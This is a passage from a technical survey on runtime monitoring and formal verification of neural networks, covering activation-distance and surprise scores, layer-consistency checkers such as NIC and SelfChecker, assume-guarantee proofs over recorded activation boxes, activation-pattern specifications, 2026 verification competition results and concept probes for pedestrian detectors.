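Convolutional layers are larger still, so Lee and colleagues average each channel over all positions in the image, leaving one number per channel. This makes the matrix manageable but can hide a small unusual object, because its activations are averaged with those of the background.

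### When activations do not follow a bell curve

Mahalanobis distance suits activations that form one bell-shaped cluster per class. After ReLU, many neurons output exactly zero for a large share of inputs and never go below it, so their values don't form a bell shape. A class can also form several clusters. If half of a neuron's training values are near 0.2 and half are near 0.8, the mean is 0.5, so a new value of 0.5 gets the best possible score even though no training value was close to it.

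Lee and colleagues support the bell-curve assumption by showing that if each class has a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, the class probabilities have the same form as those of a standard network's output layer. But a network can have such an output layer without Gaussian activations. Lee and colleagues also found that assigning each image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as the network's own answer. That is good evidence that the distance separates the classes, but a threshold for unfamiliar inputs depends on rare values at the edges of each cluster, which accuracy hardly measures.

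A density estimate avoids the assumption of a single bell curve. Kernel density estimation places a small bell curve on every training value and averages them. For one neuron with m training values xᵢ, the density at x is:

density(x) = (1 / mh) × Σ K((x − xᵢ) / h)

In this formula, Σ sums over the training values, K is the standard bell curve, and h is the bandwidth, which sets the width of each small curve. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) defines likelihood-based surprise as −log density(x), so rarer activations are more surprising.

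If the training values of h1 are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5 and the bandwidth is 0.1, the surprise is −1.0 at 0.5, −0.3 at 0.65 and 7.0 at 0.1. Although 0.65 is closer to the mean than 0.5, its surprise is higher because it falls in the gap between the training values. The result depends heavily on the bandwidth. Doubling the bandwidth to 0.2 lowers the surprise at 0.1 from 7.0 to 1.7.

Density estimates also become unreliable when there are many neurons, because even a large training set contains no examples of most combinations of activation values. Kim and colleagues could not calculate likelihood-based surprise over a whole network, so they used one layer at a time and removed neurons whose activations hardly varied.

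Their second measure, distance-based surprise, works over a whole network and needs no density. It finds the nearest training activations in the predicted class, then measures how far those are from the nearest training activations in any other class:

surprise = (distance from the new input to its nearest neighbour in the predicted class) / (distance from that neighbour to the nearest other class)

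For the input (0.7, 0.6), the activations are (0.1, 0.3, 0.1) and the network answers class A. The nearest class A record is (0.5, 0.3, 0), at a distance of 0.41. If the only class B record is (0, 0.2, 0.1), from the input (0.6, 0.6), the distance between the two records is 0.52 and the surprise is 0.41 / 0.52 = 0.79. This measure needs classes, so it does not suit a network that outputs a steering angle.

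Kim and colleagues intended surprise mainly to help developers choose test inputs. Networks were less accurate on more surprising test images from the handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 datasets. Kim and colleagues also retrained networks with 100 extra altered images, drawn from narrow or wide ranges of surprise. The widest range gave the best result in 13 of 23 comparisons, which is modest support for choosing images this way.

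Ordinary distances also depend on how a network's weights are scaled, a weakness that Armenta (2026) analyses mathematically in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*. Suppose an engineer makes h3 ten times as large and changes its output weight from −3 to −0.3. The example network still gives the same output for every input, but the surprise of (0.7, 0.6) rises from 0.79 to 0.96. Mahalanobis distance with a full covariance matrix does not change, because the matrix adjusts to the new scale. Hidden activations can still be useful. When Armenta compared them with an alternative that does not depend on scaling, the activations of the last hidden layer gave better results with five of six detectors.

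### Checking whether layers agree

Another approach is to look for contradictions between layers. If a network's early layers respond to an image as they usually do to dogs, but its later layers respond as they usually do to birds, something may be wrong even if each layer's activations look normal on their own.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *NIC*, check both the individual layers and the transitions between them. NIC stands for Neural-network Invariant Checking, after the invariants in ordinary software, which are conditions that must always hold at a given point in a program. NIC learns two kinds from normal inputs:

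- A value invariant describes the usual activations of one layer.
- A provenance invariant describes which results in one layer usually lead to which results in the next.

One layer in the tests had 802,816 neurons, too many to model directly with the next layer. Ma and colleagues therefore attach a small classifier to each layer, which predicts the class from that layer's activations alone. The provenance invariant describes the usual combinations of predictions from neighbouring layers. For example, when the classifier at one layer predicts "bird", the classifier at the layer before it may often predict "bat" but rarely "dog". A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal examples without needing abnormal ones, checks each invariant, and another combines the results.

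NIC detected more than 90% of adversarial images in most tests, and often all of them. The false alarm rate stayed below about 4% on small images but reached 7% to 16% on ImageNet. Value invariants worked better when an attack changed many pixels slightly, and provenance invariants worked better when it changed a few pixels a lot.

A later comparison was much less favourable to NIC. In *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that, at a false alarm rate of 5%, NIC detected between 6% and 83% of adversarial images, depending on the network and the attack. The networks and software differed from the original ones, so these results do not directly contradict the original figures, but they make it hard to rely on those figures for a new network.

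*DISSECTOR* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) examines how confidence changes from layer to layer. For an input the network can handle, confidence in the final answer should grow with depth, for example from 40% to 70% to 95%. If it instead goes from 60% to 20% to 90%, the input is suspect. The average AUROC was 89%.

SelfChecker uses density estimates to find out which class each layer points to. Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, build it in three steps:

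1. For every layer and every class, estimate the density of the training activations. A layer "infers" the class whose density is highest for a given input.
2. For each class the network can predict, try all combinations of layers on separate validation images and keep the one that best separates right answers from wrong ones.
3. In operation, compare the classes inferred by the chosen layers with the network's answer. If most of them differ, prepare an alarm.

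Before raising an alarm, SelfChecker takes a second, weighted vote to find the most likely alternative class. If that class is the network's own answer, SelfChecker raises no alarm. The second vote can also trigger an alarm that the first one missed. In one example, a network misclassifies a handwritten 6 as a 1. Its three convolutional layers infer 1, 6 and 6, so SelfChecker raises an alarm and suggests 6.

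Across ten combinations of networks and image sets, SelfChecker raised an alarm on 60.56% of wrong answers and 2.04% of correct ones. Dissector caught about as many wrong answers in the same tests, 60.13%, but raised false alarms on an average of 7.7% of correct ones. Part of the difference in false alarms may come from Dissector's threshold, which Xiao and colleagues had to choose because Dissector has no rule for setting one.

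Results differ widely between networks, which the averages don't show. One CIFAR-10 network was wrong on 7.8% of images, and SelfChecker caught 49% of these errors while raising false alarms on 1.2% of correct answers. That is about 386 errors caught, 397 missed and 107 false alarms per 10,000 images. The error rate among answers without an alarm is still 4.2%.

Xiao and colleagues also tested two networks that steer a car, using data with moments labelled as anomalous. SelfChecker detected 99% of these moments for the first network and 93% for the second. Its false alarm rates were only 9.4% and 4.6%, but because anomalies were rare, it raised about two false alarms for every correct one on the first network and more than three on the second.

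Speed is another obstacle. On image classifiers, SelfChecker took 35 milliseconds per check on average, slightly longer than the gap between frames from a camera that takes 30 images per second. Dissector took 50 milliseconds in the same tests. Wang and colleagues had reported only 3.3 to 5.8 milliseconds for Dissector, but Xiao and colleagues also counted the time needed to compute each layer's predictions. They accept that SelfChecker must become faster to be used in driving.

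The suggested alternative class is less useful than the alarm. Accepting the suggestion raised accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points on image sets with ten classes and slightly lowered it on those with 100. The suggestion can't help when the object belongs to no known class. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road when the network was trained without a class for dogs, and advise that the response to such an object should not depend on finding a better answer.

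SelfChecker assumes that inputs in operation resemble the training and validation data. *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks for Anomalies and Adversaries in Deployment* (Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2022) relaxes this assumption in SelfChecker++. When an input triggers an alarm, a generative network produces a similar image that looks more like the training data, and the classifier runs again on the new image. SelfChecker++ raised an alarm on 63.10% of wrong answers, slightly more than SelfChecker, but false alarms rose from 2.04% to 5.77% of correct answers.

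### Critical paths and spectral analysis

Zhao and colleagues check fewer values by following paths through the network. A path contains one neuron from each layer, or one channel average if the layer is convolutional. The search starts with a random path and replaces one neuron at a time, keeping the change if the new path detects more known anomalies. The monitor uses 21 paths for each class. For every path, a one-class model encloses the normal training values, and a vote combines the results.

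Zhao and colleagues tested 18 pairings of a network with a set of unfamiliar images. At a false alarm rate of 5%, their method detected 91% to 100% of the unfamiliar images, compared with 16% to 96% for Mahalanobis distance. This comparison favours their method, because they used known anomalies to choose its paths but applied Mahalanobis distance only to the output layer, without tuning. Some of those anomalies also came from the same image sets as the test images.

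Images of house numbers are a fairer test for the CIFAR-10 networks because they were not used to choose the paths. The method detected about 91% of them. Lee and colleagues' detector, when tuned without house numbers, reached 75.8% on a different network. The paths may therefore improve detection, but by less than the direct comparison suggests. Detection was also less reliable for adversarial images, with rates from 59% to 100%.

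Spectral analysis treats activations as a signal, like a sound recording, and examines which frequencies it contains. In *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, Arunan (2026) records activations at five points in an image classifier. Two signal-processing methods, the short-time Fourier transform and wavelets, summarise the patterns in these activations, and other measures describe the average, spread and shape of their distribution. A second network learns from these features to predict whether the classifier's answer is wrong.

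Three training runs that differed only in their random starting point gave AUROCs of 50.0%, 90.9% and 96.2%. The average of 79.0% describes none of them well. One run was no better than guessing, so engineers would need to test each trained monitor before using it.

The evidence for the frequency idea itself is weak. Arunan found that frequency content changes only 1.9% more between layers for wrong answers than for correct ones, and the two groups overlap almost completely. In the run that scored 90.9%, removing the Fourier features raised the AUROC to 95.8%. Arunan cautions that the two versions were trained for different lengths of time, but the result gives no reason to think the Fourier features help.

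### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar activations

A distance cannot detect an error if the activations look normal. The input (0.95, 0.3) gives the activations (0.65, 0.25, 0). The network assigns it to class A, but the first section supposed that its true class is B. If we leave out h3, which never varies in the class A record, the input's Mahalanobis distance from the class A mean is 0.58. The three class A training inputs each lie 1.15 away, so by this measure the misclassified input is more typical of class A than any of them.

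Kim and colleagues found the same problem in a real network for handwritten digits. In the last hidden layer, likelihood-based surprise was usually lower for one type of adversarial image than for ordinary test images, giving an AUROC of only 38%. In the first layer they examined, the AUROC for the same type of image was above 99%. Distance-based surprise also reached an AUROC of 99% in the last hidden layer. Checking several layers or using a second measure can therefore reveal inputs that one score misses.

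Ordinary mistakes may be harder to detect than altered images, because the inputs come from the same source as the training data. In Arunan's tests on such mistakes, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 32.7%, meaning that misclassified inputs were usually closer to the training activations than correctly classified ones. The classifier's confidence had a surprisingly low AUROC of 50.5%, so the test may have been unusual.

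Relative Mahalanobis distance, one proposed remedy, subtracts the distance to a single bell curve fitted to all the training data, so that variation common to every class counts for less. This can help when an unfamiliar object differs from a known class only in a few details, but it can't help with (0.95, 0.3). Engineers would need another measurement, such as a reading from a second sensor, to tell that case from a genuine class A input.

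## Activation patterns as assumptions in formal proofs

The monitors and scores described so far estimate whether an input is familiar. Engineers can also use recorded activations as an assumption in a mathematical proof about the network's output, and check that assumption in operation with a monitor. Certain outputs are then impossible while the monitor raises no alarm, which is a stronger claim than a score can support.

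### What a formal verifier proves

A formal verifier is a program that takes a network, a condition on the network's input and a forbidden output. It searches for a counterexample, which is an input that meets the condition and produces the forbidden output. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property for every input that meets the condition, usually infinitely many. It may also run out of time without an answer.

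Once the on-off state of every neuron in a ReLU network is fixed, the network is a single linear formula, which is easy to check. But the number of possible combinations of states doubles with each neuron, which makes the search slow. Verifiers therefore calculate limits on each neuron's value to rule out many combinations at once. When those limits are too loose, verifiers split the problem into cases.

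For camera images, the input condition is a bigger obstacle. Most proofs about image classifiers show that the classifier's answer for one image stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount ε. Geng and colleagues found that such proofs cover almost no new images. On the MNIST digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the largest ε in the 2021 verification competition was 0.05. Any two images of the same digit differ by clearly more than that in at least one pixel, so a new image falls outside the region around every training image.

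Allowing every possible pixel value, by contrast, is too broad. Cheng, Huang and colleagues, in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, report that this always produces counterexamples far from anything a camera would record, such as images without texture, and that experts reject them. The counterexamples are valid, because the property is false for those pixel values. But engineers need a proof about realistic images, and nobody can write down which combinations of millions of pixels are realistic.

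### The assume-guarantee method

Cheng and colleagues replace the condition on pixels with a condition on a hidden layer. They applied the method to an Audi network that takes a camera image and computes the next point and direction for a car to follow. One safety property is that the network must never suggest steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. The method has four steps:

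1. Train a small extra classifier on the activations of a layer near the output, using images that people have labelled, to recognise whether the road bends to the right.
2. Run the training images through the network and record the lowest and highest value of each neuron in that layer.
3. Ask a verifier whether any point within these limits makes the extra classifier answer "bends right" while the network suggests steering far left.
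4. In operation, check that every new image produces activations within the limits, and raise an alarm if it does not.

The verifier only has to analyse the few layers after the recorded one, however large the rest of the network is. The approach is called "assume-guarantee" because the proof assumes that the activations stay within the recorded limits and guarantees the output on that assumption.

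Limits on each neuron alone were often too loose for a proof because they allow combinations of values that never occur. Cheng and colleagues therefore sometimes also recorded the smallest and largest difference between the values of neighbouring neurons. Adding these bounds tightens the box formed by the individual limits into a polyhedron (a shape with flat sides) that is still quick to check in operation.

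They proved that the network cannot suggest steering far left in a right-hand bend, but could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead there. They suspect that a limitation of the network itself is the reason. The recorded images came from one stretch of the German A9 motorway, in varying weather and from different lanes, so the monitor may well raise alarms on other roads.

The extra classifier did not work for every condition. It did little better than chance when Cheng and colleagues tried to recognise vehicles in neighbouring lanes. A network tends to discard information that its output does not need, so the late layers may no longer represent those vehicles. Engineers could use an earlier layer, but the verifier would then have to analyse more of the network.

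### A proof for the example network

The example network needs no extra classifier. The property is that y stays above zero, which means the answer is class A. The box from the three class A training inputs is [0.5, 0.8] for h1, [0.1, 0.3] for h2 and [0, 0] for h3. Since y = 2h1 + h2 − 3h3, its lowest value in the box is 1.0 + 0.1 = 1.1 and its highest is 1.6 + 0.3 = 1.9, so every point in the box gives class A.

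As the first section showed, the pattern 110 also guarantees class A on its own, with no limits on how large the activations are.

The next table compares several assumptions. The fourth training input is (1.0, 0.8), with activations (0.2, 0.8, 0.3) and y = 0.3.

| Assumption | Limits on y | Proves class A? |
|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 are between 0 and 1, with separate limits for each neuron | −1.5 to 3 | No |
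| Box from three training inputs | 1.1 to 1.9 | Yes |
| Pattern 110 | above 0 | Yes |
| One box around four training inputs | −0.4 to 2.4 | No |
| The same box, with neighbour differences | −0.1 to 2.1 | No |
| Two boxes, one for the first three inputs and one for the fourth | 0.3 to 1.9 | Yes |

Adding one valid training input breaks the proof for a single box. The counterexample is the point (0.2, 0.1, 0.3), where y is −0.4. No input can produce this point, because h1 = 0.2 and h3 = 0.3 require the input (1.0, 0.8), which gives h2 = 0.8. The neighbour differences exclude this point but still allow (0.2, 0.4, 0.3), which no input can produce either. Dividing the record into two boxes removes the empty space between them, and the proof works again.

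A proof can also help engineers decide how far to enlarge a box. If they extend the first box by 0.15 on every side, without letting any activation go below zero, the lowest possible y is 2 × 0.35 − 3 × 0.15 = 0.25, which is still class A. The larger box accepts the input (0.6, 0.1), which the original box rejected. With an extension of 0.2, the lowest possible y reaches zero and the proof fails.

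### What the combined argument establishes

When the monitor raises no alarm, the activations lie inside the region the verifier checked, so the forbidden output cannot occur. This also holds for unfamiliar images whose activations lie inside the region.

An alarm means only that the proof does not apply to this image. For example, the input (0.7, 0.4) lies outside the class A box, but y is 0.7, so the answer is still class A. After an alarm, the system needs a response that is safe without the proof, such as slowing down or switching to another system. Cheng and colleagues also treat an alarm as a hint that the training data are incomplete or that the vehicle has left its operational design domain.

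The extra classifier can fail without raising an alarm. If the road bends to the right but the classifier does not recognise the bend, the proof does not cover that image. Cheng and colleagues call the probability of such a miss γ and state that the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ, provided the network gave safe outputs for any training images where the classifier missed the bend.

That figure can be misleading because γ is a share of all images. Suppose 10% of images show a right-hand bend and the classifier misses the bend in a fifth of those. Then γ is 2% and the guarantee holds with a probability of 98%, but it covers only 80% of the images with right-hand bends.

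The proof also has to apply to the numbers the installed network computes. Verifiers usually model the network in exact arithmetic, but hardware rounds the results. In the example network, 8-bit storage with the correct range changes y by at most about 0.01, which is harmless when the proof shows that y is at least 1.1. A property that holds by a margin of 0.001 could fail on the chip.

### Activation patterns as specifications

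Geng and colleagues use activation patterns as the specification. They require the right answer for every possible input that follows the pattern of a class, rather than only for inputs near one image. Their patterns span all the hidden layers. Each pattern requires some neurons to be on and others to be off, and leaves the rest free.

Their main proofs use the stricter patterns from the first section, which fix every neuron that is in the same state for at least 99% of a digit's training images. Fixing these states also makes the proofs easier, because the verifier can replace each of those ReLUs with a linear formula.

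The idea was tested on an MNIST network with four layers of 256 neurons, using a verifier called Marabou. For the digit 1, Marabou proved that the network classifies every possible image that follows the 99% pattern as a 1. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1 (84%), while proofs around individual training images cover none of them.

A looser pattern, containing only the neurons that never changed state across training images of a 1, covers 99% of the test images but is too weak for the proof. Even when Geng and colleagues also required each pixel to stay within 0.2 of its value in one image, the verifier could rule out only two of the nine wrong digits.

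They also checked whether patterns for different digits overlap, since an input that followed two patterns would need two different answers. For every pair of digits, they could construct an input that followed both of the looser patterns, but they proved that no input follows both of the 99% patterns.

The results were weaker on the small photographs in CIFAR-10. No neuron stayed in the same state for every training image of a class, so Geng and colleagues lowered the threshold to as little as 90% and combined each pattern with a limit on pixel changes. They tested seven images for which the competition had already produced counterexamples with smaller pixel changes. At ten times the usual limit, they proved three of the seven safe, each against only one wrong class.

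### The search for minimal patterns

A 99% pattern usually contains neurons that the proof does not need, and each one excludes valid inputs. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* describes ways to remove them. A pattern is minimal if removing any neuron from it would break the proof.

In the example network, the pattern 110 is not minimal, because y is still at least 2h1 if h2 may be on or off, so the proof still holds. Freeing h1 as well would admit the input (0.3, 0.3), where y is 0 and the answer is class B. Freeing h3 instead would admit (0.81, 0.8), where y is −0.27. The minimal pattern is therefore "h1 on, h3 off", which now covers (0.6, 0.1). Freeing h1 first instead of h2 leads to a different minimal pattern, "h2 on, h3 off", so the result depends on the order of the search.

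The simplest method, Coarsen, frees one neuron at a time, runs the verifier, and keeps the change if the proof still holds. StochCoarsen saves time by freeing random groups of neurons. OptAdvPrune starts from adversarial images and keeps the neurons whose states in those images contradict the pattern, because these neurons may be excluding the wrong answers. It uses the verifier only towards the end.

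The table gives the results for the digit 1 on an MNIST network with 1,024 hidden neurons.

| Method | Neurons in the pattern | Verifier runs | Test images covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 99% pattern | 745 | 1 | 70% |
| Coarsen | 491 | 745 | 99% |
| StochCoarsen | 559 | 27 | 94% |
| OptAdvPrune | 630 | 18 | 86% |

Removing about a third of the neurons raises coverage from 70% to 99%. The 70% is lower than the 84% that Geng and colleagues reported for the same kind of pattern, and the difference is unexplained, but the improvement is large from either starting point. Coarsen's 745 runs, each limited to five minutes, can take up to 62 hours. If a run reaches the limit, Coarsen keeps the neuron, so a pattern may contain neurons that a longer run would have removed.

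Coverage can be much lower on other tasks. For one type of head-on encounter in ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, a pattern covered 26% of the situations where the correct advice is a weak left turn. Removing unnecessary neurons raised coverage only to 32%.

None of these methods could produce a proof for VGG-19, a large image classifier with 8,192 neurons in the fully connected layers alone. OptAdvPrune could still estimate which neurons mattered, and the estimated patterns rejected every adversarial image in the tests. But each pattern covered only about 40% of its class's training images on average, and the tests don't prove that the patterns would reject every possible adversarial image.

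### Prophecy and runway guidance

Gopinath and colleagues applied Prophecy, their tool for turning recorded activations into rules, to TaxiNet, a runway guidance network. TaxiNet takes a camera image and estimates an aircraft's heading error and its distance from the centre line. These outputs are numbers rather than classes, so each property has to be a range.

The properties were of two kinds. A safety property limits the network's output, for example by requiring the estimated distance from the centre line to stay below a maximum. A correctness property requires the estimate to be close to the aircraft's true position. A verifier can prove that a rule implies a safety property, because the activations and the output are both part of the network. The true position is not part of the network, so a rule for correctness cannot be proved this way and can only be tested on labelled images.

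Another way to describe realistic runway images is to generate them. One taxiing controller in the 2026 verification competition has an image generator attached to its input. The generator turns the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for other visual variation into an image, so the verifier handles four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. A proof then covers every image the generator can produce, but engineers still need evidence that real images resemble them.

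### Can a pattern certify the network's mistakes?

A pattern describes what the network does, which may be wrong, so a proof based on the pattern may confirm an error. This happens for the input (0.95, 0.3) if the true class is B.

The MNIST results suggest how often this could happen. Of the 10,000 test images, 7,815 follow the 99% pattern of their own digit and 24 follow the pattern of a different one. If a verifier has proved that every input following a pattern is classified as that pattern's digit, the network will contradict the label on any of those 24 images that follow it. No test image of another digit followed the pattern for 1.

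Geng and colleagues reply that wrong labels partly cause the problem, and that the patterns would separate the classes properly without the mislabelled images. That is plausible for a few dozen handwritten digits. The argument would not help if a network had learned a consistent mistake from thousands of training images, because the mistake would then be part of the pattern.

Minimal patterns strengthen the objection. Removing constraints on neurons lets the pattern cover more of the inputs that the network assigns to the class, whether or not it classifies them correctly. A pattern that covered all of them would guarantee only that the network outputs "1" whenever it outputs "1", which is true of any network, however inaccurate.

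The assume-guarantee method handles this problem better because engineers choose the property to be proved, in this case that the network does not steer far left in a right-hand bend. The recorded activations only limit where the proof applies. If the network had learned to steer far left in such bends, the proof would fail. The extra classifier still depends on labelled images, but engineers can measure its errors separately.

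The specification can also come from a different program. Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*, do this for networks that have replaced older, well-tested algorithms. They record the decisions of two older algorithms, find regions of the input where both avoid certain outputs, and turn those regions into rules. One rule for video streaming allows only the two lowest quality levels when the player has about one video segment in reserve and recent downloads were slow.

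Three versions of Pensieve, a neural network for choosing video quality, satisfied these rules in 97% to 99% of the test cases where a rule applied, but rules applied in only 13% to 26% of cases. One of the older algorithms violated the rules in 13% of its own cases, so a violation does not always mean the network is wrong. The approach also needs a trusted algorithm for the same task and a small number of meaningful inputs, which a network that works directly on camera images does not have.

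### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The yearly verification competition gives a good picture of current limits. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The table shows how the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, did on six sets of problems.

| Network | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
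|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| ResNet for small photographs | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Whether a proof is possible no longer depends on network size alone. The winner solved every problem for VGG-16 but left more than a third undecided for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The amount of change a problem allows also matters, and some VGG-16 problems allow only a single pixel to change. No tool proved any property of the traffic sign classifiers, which store most of their weights as +1 or −1.

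One set of problems applies recorded boxes to language. Its designers took sentences that a chatbot's safety filter should recognise, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and reworded each one in several ways. A language model converted every version into 30 numbers, and a box around those numbers became the input condition for a small classifier. The winner proved 418 of the 1,080 cases and found counterexamples in the other 662. As with the box around four training inputs, a counterexample may be a point that no real sentence produces. The proofs also cover only the small classifier, because verifying the language model would be a far larger problem.

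Verifiers can be wrong as well. The winner gave one incorrect answer, on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but false proofs would be hard to detect on this set because its designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second without an incorrect answer. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that a separate program can check, so users would not have to trust the verifier.

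## Testing whether layers represent the concepts engineers expect

A proof about recorded activations can rule out a forbidden output even if no one knows what the activations mean. If engineers also want to know whether a hidden layer represents something specific, such as a pedestrian's head, they have to write down what the layer should represent and test for it. The extra classifier for right-hand bends in the previous section was a test of this kind.

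### Requirements for a pedestrian detector

A typical pedestrian detector draws boxes around people. It has no output for eyes, arms or legs, so engineers cannot see from its answers whether it relates these parts to a person. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, looks for them in the hidden layers instead. Her thesis, which she wrote while working with the car supplier Continental, sets out several requirements:

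- **Relevant concepts:** The network should represent concepts that matter for its task. A parked car may hide everything but a person's face, so a detector that does not represent eyes or faces could miss that person.
- **Similar concepts:** Arms and legs should have more similar representations than arms and eyes.
- **Irrelevant differences:** A leg should have much the same representation whether the person is near or far away. Street lights often stand where pedestrians wait, but they should not count as evidence of a pedestrian.
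- **Sensible rules:** The network's answers should agree with general knowledge, for example that eyes usually belong to a person or an animal.

The word "usually" is necessary because such rules have exceptions. People do not normally hang in the air, but Schwalbe points out that protesters sometimes hang from bridges.

### Fitting a probe to a layer

Concept embedding analysis tests whether engineers can read a concept from a layer's activations. Schwalbe's version has five steps:

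1. Collect images and mark the area where the concept appears.
2. Run the images through the finished network and save the output of one layer.
3. Train a small linear model to predict from these activations where the concept appears. The network itself does not change.
4. Test the linear model on new images.
5. Repeat this for other layers and keep the best score.

The linear model is known as a probe. In a convolutional layer, it calculates the same formula at every position in the image:

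p = sigmoid(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of channel activations at that position, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The weights also form a concept vector, which points in the direction activations move when the concept appears.

The probe is deliberately simple because a large one could learn to recognise eyes by itself from any layer that preserves enough of the image. The test would then measure the probe's ability rather than the layer's content.

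Schwalbe scores a probe by intersection over union (IoU), the area the prediction and the label share divided by the area they cover together. If a head covers 20 positions and the probe marks 25, of which 15 are correct, the shared area is 15 and the combined area is 30, so the score is 0.5. A perfect probe would score 1.

### Scores for body parts

Schwalbe tested two object detectors that share the SSD design, one trained on computer-generated street scenes and the other on real ones. She examined 20 layers in each, using about 19,000 labelled photographs, and combined ten probes for every body part and layer. The table gives the score in the best layer.

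| Body part | Trained on generated images | Trained on real images |
|---|---|---|
| Leg | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Arm | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Ankle | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Wrist | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Eye | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Nose | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The choice of layer made a larger difference in DeepLabV3, a network that assigns a class to every pixel. The score for legs rose from 0.12 in an early layer to 0.42 in a late one, and the score for eyes rose from 0.10 to 0.35.

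All these scores are low, but that does not prove the networks lack the concepts. Schwalbe derived the labelled areas from skeleton points such as elbows and knees, so the labels are only approximate. Late layers also have far fewer positions than the image has pixels, which makes it hard to outline a wrist. A poorly trained probe can also lower the score. A fixed pass mark would therefore be hard to justify, and comparisons between layers or networks are more informative.

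With only two networks, Schwalbe's comparison of the SSD detectors cannot establish her conclusion that more accurate detectors represent body parts better. She links the difference in their scores to their accuracy, which also differed by a factor of about 1.5. But she names the detector trained on real images as the more accurate one, and it has the lower scores, so the result contradicts her conclusion unless she swapped a label.

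Small parts such as eyes and wrists tended to score best in earlier layers than arms and legs did. An engineer who examined only one layer could therefore wrongly conclude that a concept was missing.

Schwalbe tested whether similar concepts have similar representations by comparing the concept vectors by cosine similarity. In three networks, the vector for arms was most similar to the one for hands, and the vector for legs was most similar to the one for feet. This agrees with the requirement, but hands also appear next to arms in photographs, so the probes may partly have learned the same surroundings.

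She also trained a separate probe for people at each of three distances. The vectors for near and far people differed most but were still similar. A probe trained on all distances gave no sign that the representation of body parts depended on distance.

### Checking rules about concepts

Once probes can locate body parts, engineers can compare the probes' results with the detector's output. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, check the rule that heads and limbs belong to a person. If a probe finds a head or limb where the detector reports no person, this suggests that the detector has missed someone.

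Probes and detectors give degrees of confidence rather than definite answers, so the rule uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. Let a be the probe's confidence that a pixel shows a body part, and b the detector's confidence that there is a person close by. One version of the rule is:

- truth = min(1, 1 − a + b)
- alarm value = 1 − truth

| Body part (a) | Person close by (b) | Truth | Alarm value |
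|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

With an alarm limit of 0.5, only the middle case raises an alarm. Ordinary yes-or-no logic with a cut-off of 0.5 would treat the last case as an equally serious breach, even though both confidences are close to the cut-off.

The words "close by" are there because a probe's coarse output can extend past the edge of a person and cause false alarms along the outline. The monitor can also average the alarm values of neighbouring pixels so a single odd pixel does not trigger it.

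Schwalbe and colleagues applied two such rules to the object detectors Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet D1. They report that a single rule uncovered a substantial share of the detection errors with little extra computation, and that fuzzy logic gave a slight advantage over yes-or-no logic. Engineers can also use the scores before deployment to compare networks or select strange images for inspection.

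The check raises no alarm if the probe also misses the body part. The probe and the detector use activations from the same network, so darkness or an unusual posture may well cause errors in both.

Schwalbe's thesis also describes a way to extract rules from a network instead of writing them in advance. Probes turn the activations into statements such as "there is an eye here". A program then searches for logical rules that reproduce the network's answers from these statements and the positions of the detected features. In a test with generated faces, the rules closely matched the network's answers. A reviewer might notice from the rules, for example, that the network responds to eyes and a nose regardless of how they are arranged.

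### Where concept tests fit in a safety argument

Schwalbe's template for a safety argument starts from three kinds of error and requires evidence against each. A network may fail on ordinary new images because it has fitted its training data too closely, react badly to small changes in the input, or have faulty internal logic.

She combines the template with a catalogue of methods that can supply this evidence, sorted by the stage of development at which engineers use them and by whether they improve the network, demonstrate a property or reduce the remaining risk. Sorting them this way revealed a shortage of methods that measure whether a network follows general knowledge about its task. Concept tests are meant to fill this gap.

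For a pedestrian detector, the goal might be that faulty internal logic does not cause it to miss partly hidden people. The rule about body parts makes this goal measurable. The rule's average score on test images provides evidence before deployment, and the monitor reduces the risk from remaining errors.

### Readable but unused concepts

The main objection to concept tests is that a probe shows only what information a layer contains. Later layers may ignore that information, so a network can pass the test even if its outputs depend on something else.

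This can happen in the example network. Suppose x1 + 3x2 measures the brightness of an image. For any input with the pattern 110, a probe can calculate the brightness exactly as 2 − h1 + 2h2. For the input (0.8, 0.3), the activations are (0.5, 0.1, 0) and the probe correctly gives 1.7. Engineers still can't tell from this perfect score whether the output uses brightness.

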